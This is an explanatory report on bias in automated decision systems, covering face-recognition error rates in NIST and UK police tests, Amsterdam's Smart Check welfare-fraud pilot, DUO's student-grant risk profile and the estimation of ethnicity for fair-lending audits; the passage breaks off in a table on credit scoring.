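The main weakness of face recognition has been sampling bias. Developers have often trained and tested the software on collections with few dark-skinned, elderly or female faces, then sold it for use on everyone. The developers of the health-care score, by contrast, had ample records on black patients but trained their model on the wrong outcome. Face recognition has a clearer target, since two photographs either show the same person or do not.

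### Three tasks

Face analysis estimates an attribute such as gender or age from one photograph, without establishing who the person is. Verification compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as when a smartphone checks its owner's face. Identification compares one photograph, called the probe, with every face in a database and returns the closest candidates. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes identification as the task police use.

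The harm from a mistake depends on the task. An error in age estimation may let a child buy alcohol. A false match in verification can let a stranger unlock someone's phone, while a false match in a database search can make an innocent person a suspect.

### How one threshold produces unequal errors

Software for verification and identification converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. Developers train it on many photographs of many people until two photographs of the same person get a high similarity score and photographs of different people get a low one. The model learns the details that distinguish the people in its training set. If that set contains few elderly West African women, the model has little chance to learn how to tell them apart, and it will tend to give two different women from that group too high a score.

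The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, tests face recognition software from around the world. Its *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positive rates differ between groups when one group's scores are shifted relative to another's, and that underrepresentation in the training data can cause this shift.

Suppose scores between strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average is 0.4 in Group A, which the training data covered well, and 0.5 in Group B, which they did not. The operator declares a match whenever a score exceeds the threshold. The false match rate, the share of comparisons between strangers that the software wrongly accepts, is then as follows.

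| Threshold | False match rate, Group A | False match rate, Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 44 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 741 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 31,600 | 110 |

If one group's similarity scores are modestly higher than another's, its false match rate can be many times higher, because false matches come from the far end of the score distribution. Raising the match threshold makes false matches rarer in both groups but increases the ratio between their rates, so the ratio can be large even when there are very few mistakes.

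Missed matches depend heavily on image quality, according to NIST. A badly lit photograph of a dark-skinned person loses detail, and a camera fixed at one height captures very tall and very short people at an angle. Better lighting and cameras can reduce these errors, but false matches between strangers occur even in high-quality portraits.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) brought the problem to public attention. The study tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from an image of their face. It began with two existing benchmarks, the collections of photographs that developers use to measure accuracy. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the other, Adience.

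A benchmark like that can hide a high error rate for darker-skinned people. For example, a product that misclassifies 1% of lighter-skinned people and 20% of darker-skinned people would have an error rate of 3.6% on a benchmark with Adience's proportions, but 10.5% on one split equally between the two groups.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They classified skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and compared four groups by skin type and gender. IBM's product misclassified the gender of 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The figures were 34.5% and 0.8% for Face++, and 20.8% and 0% for Microsoft. Separate error rates for gender and for skin type would have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated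 among darker-skinned women.

The study had no access to the companies' training data, so it showed a disparity but could not prove the cause. It also didn't test whether the software could recognise individuals, though people often cite it as if it had. All three companies soon released new versions. When Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% at IBM, 4.1% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. This quick improvement suggests that the original errors had more to do with the companies' choices than with any inherent difficulty in the task.

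### NIST's tests of matching and age estimation

NIST said on publication that its 2019 study of face recognition used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government databases. The mugshots among them came with a record of race, but the other collections gave only country of birth. The study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), therefore compared people from 24 countries that had relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable proxy for ethnicity.

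In NIST's tests of one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. This is some of the best evidence that training data matter, because the developers of those algorithms probably trained them on more Asian faces. The evidence is indirect because NIST tests finished products and does not see how companies built them.

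NIST's current test compares high-quality portraits of two strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then calculates the rate for each of 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes). CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by a company that sells face comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the results. According to that analysis, in March 2025 the most accurate system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These groups are the two extremes, so most gaps are smaller, but the system with the best overall accuracy can still have very uneven false match rates across groups.

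NIST tests age estimation separately from face recognition. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) had been updated twelve times by August 2025. The first edition covered six algorithms. On visa photographs, the best average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women than for men. Accuracy also varied with age and region of birth, and no algorithm was best for every group.

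The direction of an error matters as well as its size. The NIST tests include a "Challenge-25" rule, under which a shop asks for identification only if the software estimates that a customer is under 25. If the software overestimates one group's ages by five years, a 20-year-old from that group passes unchallenged, and some 17-year-olds may too. If it underestimates another group's ages by five years, the shop will challenge 29-year-olds from that group. Hanaoka and colleagues measure the two harms separately, as "ineffectiveness" and "inconvenience". Average error does not distinguish between them, because five years too many and five years too few count the same.

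### The UK police database

The clearest evidence on database searches comes from Britain. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces search it about 25,000 times a month, typically with a picture from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. A trained operator reviews the search results, an investigating officer checks any match, and police treat it as intelligence, not evidence.

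In December 2025, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published an independent test of Cognitec's search software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers photographed 401 volunteers, recruited through acting agencies and the police cadets. The researchers then searched for these volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any candidate scoring above the threshold was a false positive.

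| | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True positive rate, everyone** | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **False positive rate, everyone** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
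| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for black women was about 100 times that for white women. At 0.7, it was only about five times as high, but the lower threshold was much worse for black women because nearly three-quarters of searches with their pictures returned a stranger. Age also made a difference at 0.8, where the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

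A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false positives, but the software missed matches more often for some ethnic groups than for others. At that setting, it found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of black volunteers. A missed match harms the investigation, or perhaps the victim, more than the person in the picture.

The people at risk from a false positive are those whose custody photographs are in the database. To estimate who would be falsely matched in practice, the laboratory reweighted its results to match the ethnicity and gender of people arrested in England and Wales. Black women accounted for 1% of arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.7. Asian men accounted for 7% of arrests and 27% of false candidates, while white men accounted for 69% of arrests and 29% of false candidates. Unlike the real database, the test database contained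 equal numbers from each group, so these shares indicate the direction of the bias better than its size.

The real database is also about 100 times larger. If each comparison of two different people has a probability f of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a search of N photographs returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. When f is one in ten million, this probability is 1.8% for 180,000 photographs and 85% for 19 million. NIST warns that some search software does not compare photographs one pair at a time, so only a full-scale test could establish the true rate. The rate would also be different for blurred CCTV images.

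#### How police chose the threshold

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the Home Office published the report. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to reconstruct how the chiefs responded. After the laboratory reported its findings in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council told forces to raise the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and a month later the council reversed the decision.

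The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the police lost. The laboratory results suggest that most of the missing leads were worthless, because raising the threshold removed many more false matches than true ones. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and the true match for a poor CCTV image may also score below a high threshold. Police could have found out by following up a sample of the discarded candidates. The documents that Wilding and Boffey describe record complaints about lost leads, but the reporters mention no such follow-up.

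The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office said that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the software reaches that level only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where at least 9.9% of searches for black women who were not in the database produced a false match. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the Home Office's statement that the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

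#### The response in 2026

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing. The APCC, the association of elected commissioners who oversee local police forces, concluded that forces had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

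Police reissued their guidance on checking matches by eye, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. According to CaraComp's summary of the inspectors' November 2026 findings, forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on those matches without making enough other checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. The Home Office had cited human review as the main protection against the software's bias, and these findings weaken that defence considerably.

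The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police suspended its live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. That system scans passers-by in real time and is separate from the national database. The ICO's audits of police forces found both good practice and areas for improvement. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the ICO had called on police to follow its recommendations.

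The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. In late 2025, it expected police to start using the algorithm in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) now gives a start date of 2027. The same announcement calls the algorithm "without bias", whereas the earlier summary said only that police could use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. A test with 401 volunteers, only 60 of them black women, can miss a real difference. Even the old software had no statistically significant gap in false positives at a threshold of 0.85, although the rate was 1.2% for black women and zero for white women.

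The government also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, with a new watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise.

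### FHIBE, a dataset built on consent

Testing a system on every group requires photographs of people from every group, and researchers have often gathered them without asking permission. After *Gender Shades*, IBM tried to make face data more diverse by compiling a collection of about a million photographs from the website Flickr, most of which showed people who did not know they were in it.

Sony AI created the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues presented it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (*Nature*, November 2025). Participants gave informed consent, received at least the local minimum wage and can withdraw their pictures. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had to assign gender and skin type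 from photographs and public information. Labels for features such as hairstyle, lighting and pose help researchers investigate why a model fails.

The Sony team used the dataset to test existing models. Some were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced part of the difference to greater variation in hairstyles. Counting the women in the training data would not have revealed this cause. The team also tested a model that answers questions about pictures. When asked a neutral question about a person's occupation, it sometimes gave stereotyped answers such as "drug dealer" or "sex worker", more often for some ancestry and pronoun groups.

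FHIBE is most useful for finding common errors and their causes. It is too small to measure rare false matches, which requires a very large collection. For example, a group of 40 people with five photographs each gives 19,500 comparisons between different people. At a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, a tester would expect fewer than one false match, too few to estimate the group's rate. NIST can measure such rare errors because it has millions of visa and police photographs, but it did not obtain them by recruiting volunteers. The British test combined the two approaches, using photographs of consenting volunteers as probes and police custody photographs as the database.

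### The limits of better data

Error rates can differ between groups even when the training data are balanced. NIST attributes false positives primarily to anatomical similarity between faces, and names under-representation in training data as one possible cause of the differences between groups. Hairstyles, lighting and camera angles can also affect groups differently, even when each group has the same number of photographs. A dataset balanced separately by ethnicity and gender may still include few elderly black women. A developer therefore has to measure errors for each combination of attributes after training.

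Operators can also reduce the harm without new training data. In the British test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate for black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the share of black women the software correctly found fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Using a single threshold strict enough for the worst-served group avoids the legal difficulty of setting a different one for each ethnicity, and the need to guess the ethnicity of a person in a blurred picture. Raising the threshold would probably lose more correct matches with real police images, but the police would have to measure that loss before they could use it to justify the lower threshold.

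The privacy objection is harder to answer, because testing for ethnic bias requires photographs linked to ethnicity. EU law allows ethnicity data to be used this way only under strict conditions. Consent and pay protect the people in a collection like FHIBE, but they make it expensive and limit its size. Using existing police photographs avoids that expense, but the people in them had little choice about being photographed, and the British inspectors found that forces were keeping custody images they should have deleted. The fairest compromise is probably to use consenting volunteers where there are enough of them and to give an independent laboratory restricted access to large official collections for testing, neither of which requires a company to copy faces from the internet.

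The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that face recognition is too dangerous and invasive for police to use even if it makes no mistakes (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). A perfect system could identify everyone at a protest. Webster also describes live recognition as intrusive and in direct conflict with rights such as privacy and peaceful assembly, but supports its use under a clear law.

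The Home Office points to the system's benefits. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. This is evidence that the technology can find suspects, but only legal limits on its use can address the objection about protests. Greater accuracy may encourage wider use. If a new algorithm halves the rate of false matches and police triple the number of searches, they will wrongly match 50% more people than before.

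## Dutch fraud checks on welfare and student grants

A benefits office learns whether an application was wrong only if somebody investigates it, so its records depend on whom its staff chose to suspect. This affects any model that learns from past fraud checks. Face recognition tests can avoid the problem because researchers can recruit volunteers and know for certain who is in each photograph.

The best-known Dutch failure is the childcare-benefits scandal. The tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud among recipients and treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. It wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de rapporteurs* (2023), parliament then asked ministers to remove tainted data, risk models and the use of nationality from the whole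 of government. The cabinet declined to ban nationality and ethnicity from risk profiles altogether, although Amnesty International argues that using them violates the right to non-discrimination.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on a fairer system, Smart Check, in 2019. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and studied it with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Their account, published in June 2025, is also available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier results exactly, so small differences in the figures are unreliable.

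When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening so that investigators could look into fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and treat groups more equally. The city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year.

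The software could not refuse an application. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another investigated it and a third decided.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, income, housing situation, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

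The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council raised three objections in March 2022. An early version used year of birth, which the council considered discriminatory. The council called the processing of so much personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

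The city removed age and some other inputs but went ahead with Smart Check. Its elected councillors heard about the system only in March 2023, shortly before the live pilot.

### Training on suspects

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Each file had a label for whether the case had been worth investigating, though the city admitted that this was partly a matter of opinion. People whom nobody had suspected had no label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine whose true outcome is known.

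Selective labels can bias a model in either direction. Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 50 (5%) have made a serious error. Caseworkers investigate 100 people in Group A on slight suspicion and find 40 errors. In Group B, they investigate only the 40 most suspicious people and find 30. Errors appear in 40% of Group A's files and 75% of Group B's, so a model trained on the files will rate Group B as riskier, even though the caseworkers distrusted Group A more. If the developers instead assume that everyone who wasn't investigated made no error, the rates become 4% and 3%, and Group A looks riskier.

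Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the records that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that this often fails for selective labels, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If caseworkers always approve a certain kind of application without checking it, the data contain no results for that kind that could be given more weight. The three researchers suggest that where experts reliably reach the same judgement, developers can use that judgement as the missing label, which helps only if the experts are right.

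A more direct remedy is to investigate some applications at random. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, however, checking 1,000 would uncover only about 30 frauds, too few to compare ethnic groups reliably, and about 970 people who had not committed fraud would be investigated.

### The city's choice of measure

Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model:

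| Measure | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model did worse for non-Dutch people on three of these measures. On the fourth, the share of flags that were mistaken, it did worse for Dutch people. Measures like these generally cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ, so the city had to choose among them. It chose the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

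The false positive share is also more practical to calculate because it requires only the size of each group and the results for the people the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires results for people the model did not flag.

Even if a model wrongly flags the same share of each group, people who made no error can be more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch files and 60% of the non-Dutch files were labelled "investigation-worthy". If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would flag 28% of the Dutch people who were not worth investigating and 37% of such people in the non-Dutch group.

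In May 2022, the city tested the model on applications from the previous year, which investigators rechecked without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. That month, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) stated that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check did not use age, gender or nationality, so the bias must have come from other inputs or from the labels.

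The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before replacing staff. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighing

To correct the bias against migrants, the developers turned to reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, described. It is one of several training methods that reduce disparities, and it changes neither the labels nor the learning algorithm. Each training file receives a weight:

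w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The numerator is the share of files that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Combinations rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

In an invented set of 100 files, 40 concern people with a migration background and 60 concern others. The label "case" appears on 24 of the 40 (60%) and 16 of the 60 (27%), so 40% of all files are cases. For cases with a migration background, the weight is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.24 = 0.67.

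| Group and label | Files | Weight | Weighted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration background, case | 24 | 0.67 | 16 |
| Migration background, no case | 16 | 1.50 | 24 |
| Others, case | 16 | 1.50 | 24 |
| Others, no case | 44 | 0.82 | 36 |

After weighting, cases make up 16 of 40 files in the first group and 24 of 60 in the second, or 40% of each. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) explains that the program uses the weights when it adds up its errors during training. A mistake on a file with a weight of 1.5 counts one and a half times, so using inputs that merely indicate migration background does less to reduce the total error. The developers need to know each person's group to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use that information.

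Reweighing treats the whole difference between 60% and 27% as something to remove. This may be the right correction if caseworkers mislabelled migrants' files, but it creates errors if the labels are accurate. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels. Reweighing brought selection rates closer together, partly by making the model miss more real cases in the group that had more of them. When that group was a minority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from these extra misses. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed them.

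Ionescu and colleagues were considering medicine, where a missed case means a patient goes untreated. In a fraud check, a person the model misses avoids an investigation, so the burden shifts to the other group.

Amsterdam reweighted its files by Western and non-Western nationality. Among files that merited investigation, it gave less weight to those of applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those of applicants with a Western one. It did the reverse for files that did not merit investigation. When it tested the new model on the earlier applications, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

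But the weights also made the share of flags that were mistaken more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch people. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and the weights widened that gap, which the city had not tested for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in a particular neighbourhood.

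### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the model's accuracy differ. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city concluded in its final evaluation that the model appeared to outperform the old method and reduced false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both findings on accuracy are less certain because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could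 not compare its decisions with theirs on the same applications.

The training files help to explain why the model flagged so many people. More than half were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare claimants. Suppose that exactly half of the files had this label and that 7% of ordinary applicants deserve investigation. In the files, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 adjusts them for ordinary applicants and gives 0.096, a probability of about 9%. The model would then flag people who were very probably entitled to their benefits. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

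The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The weights may have corrected a gap that existed among past suspects but was smaller, or absent, among applicants in general, which would have pushed the model too far the other way. The reversal could also be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 22% gap would amount to 98 women and 80 men, a difference that could easily be chance. At rates of 25% and 30.5%, the same relative gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

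Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the system was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to refine it. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

### DUO's risk profile

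DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, used a much simpler system for eleven years from 2012. Students who live away from home receive a larger grant, and some claim it while living with their parents. DUO gave each recipient a risk score from 0 to 180 based on age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents received higher scores. Staff reviewed students in order of score and selected by hand which ones inspectors would visit at home.

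In 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had defended against DUO had a migration background. A spokesman told DutchNews.nl (2023) that DUO did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on them. DUO had not formally evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012. It stopped using the profile in June 2023.

DUO then hired the non-profit Algorithm Audit. Since the agency held no data on ethnicity, Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these figures for 2014, where a non-European background means that the student or a parent was born outside Europe:

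| Stage | Students | With a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Found to be misusing the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high score, 6.2 times as likely to be selected, and 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse.

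Type of education and distance from the parents' home acted as proxies for a non-European background. Students with this background made up 63.3% of recipients at the lowest vocational levels but only 13.2% at universities, and they more often lived near their parents. Age had the opposite effect, because these students were older on average and the profile gave younger students more points, but this effect was too small to offset the other two.

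Staff made the disparity much worse. Among students with a high score, they selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and suggested that their instructions may have caused the disparity. For example, staff did not send inspectors to student houses but counted living with relatives as a reason for a visit.

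The last row of the table does not prove that students with a non-European background cheated more, because DUO found misuse mainly where it looked for it. The audit's figures also imply that inspectors reported misuse in about 60% of visits to these students and 17% of visits to everyone else. Extra checks alone do not explain that gap. It could come from real differences in behaviour, better targeting, or inspectors accepting weaker evidence against some students. DUO had also checked some students at random, but the sample was too small to show which explanation was right.

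The cabinet concluded in March 2024 that DUO had discriminated indirectly but not directly, and apologised. The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria and ruled the algorithm unlawful, Computable reported. DUO's own research found too weak a statistical link between type of education and misuse, according to a ministerial answer in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. Distance from parents was consistently linked to misuse, according to another document there, but staff selected students living within two kilometres of their parents even more often than the scores implied.

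The government set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants to around 10,000 people. In April 2026, it announced a further €80 million for compensation. Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation* reports that those who lost money will receive €2,000 and that another 12,000 who had only a home visit may receive €500. Students can ask for an individual assessment instead, and the last cases may take until 2030. The scheme also pays students who did cheat, because discrimination made the evidence against them unlawful.

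### Two readings of Amsterdam

De Zwart sees Smart Check as evidence that no technical adjustment can make such a system fair. In November 2023, he advised Amsterdam to stop because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. The failure is hard to blame on carelessness, since a different bias appeared even after the city had consulted experts, excluded sensitive inputs, tested for bias and corrected what it found.

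On the other reading, the pilot worked as a pilot should, because it exposed the faults after nearly 1,600 applications. DUO, by contrast, sent inspectors to students' homes for eleven years without an evaluation. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out that independent tests of public systems in use are still rare.

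The second reading fits the evidence better, though it does not vindicate the model. One failed attempt, with a badly set threshold and training files drawn only from suspects, does not prove that a fair model is impossible. But de Koning's extra year would not have solved the problem of selective labels unless the city had also investigated people whom neither caseworkers nor the model had flagged. That would have strengthened the council's objection that this is disproportionate when about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

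Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the decision for this reason. By March 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times. Groot Wassink had demanded certainty that the model would not discriminate, a standard the caseworkers could not meet. The better reason to stop was that the pilot risked discrimination without clearly improving detection.

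A more useful test would be to have the model and caseworkers assess the same applications, then have investigators check the flagged ones without knowing who or what flagged them. The city could decide beforehand how large a gap between groups it would tolerate and how many applications it needs to measure that gap. Dutch organisations are now drafting a technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination. TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how closely such measurements match the legal test.

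## Credit scoring: proxies, missing data and fairer alternatives

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex and age. Its detailed rules, known as Regulation B, generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their ethnicity or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because federal law requires lenders to collect and report this information. The ban makes deliberate discrimination harder, but it also leaves most lenders without the data they need to test their models for bias. The Dutch student grants agency also lacked data on ethnicity, but the national statistics office supplied group totals, whereas American lenders have to estimate the missing information.

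### Estimating ethnicity from a name and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two sets of census figures: the ethnic make-up of people with each surname, and the places where each ethnic group lives. For surname s, neighbourhood g and ethnic group r, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)].

P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in the neighbourhood. The denominator sums the same product over all groups, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

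Suppose that 50% of people with a certain surname are black, 45% are white and 5% belong to other groups. An applicant with this surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 4 in every 100,000 black Americans, 0.5 in every 100,000 white Americans and 1 in every 100,000 people from other groups. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its neighbourhood figure gives 0.5 × 4 = 2, 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which add up to 2.275. The probability that the applicant is black is therefore 2/2.275, or 88%. If the same person moved to a neighbourhood where the three figures were 0.2, 1.5 and 0.5, the probability would fall to 12.5%.

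The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within an ethnic group, which is only roughly true. It gives a black applicant with a common surname in a mostly white area a low probability of being black, and it can be wrong about people who took a spouse's name. Census figures describe residents, who may differ from loan applicants. The estimates can be too poor to use for small groups. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's independent review of an online lender, left out Native American and multiracial applicants for this reason.

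These errors can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants in each of two areas. Area A is 80% black and 20% white, and Area B is the reverse. The lender approves 50% of black and 60% of white applicants in Area A, and 70% of black and 80% of white applicants in Area B. For simplicity, the lender estimates ethnicity from the area alone.

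| Method | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ethnicity | 54.0% | 76.0% | 22.0 points | 0.71 |
| Assign each applicant to the likelier group | 52.0% | 78.0% | 26.0 points | 0.67 |
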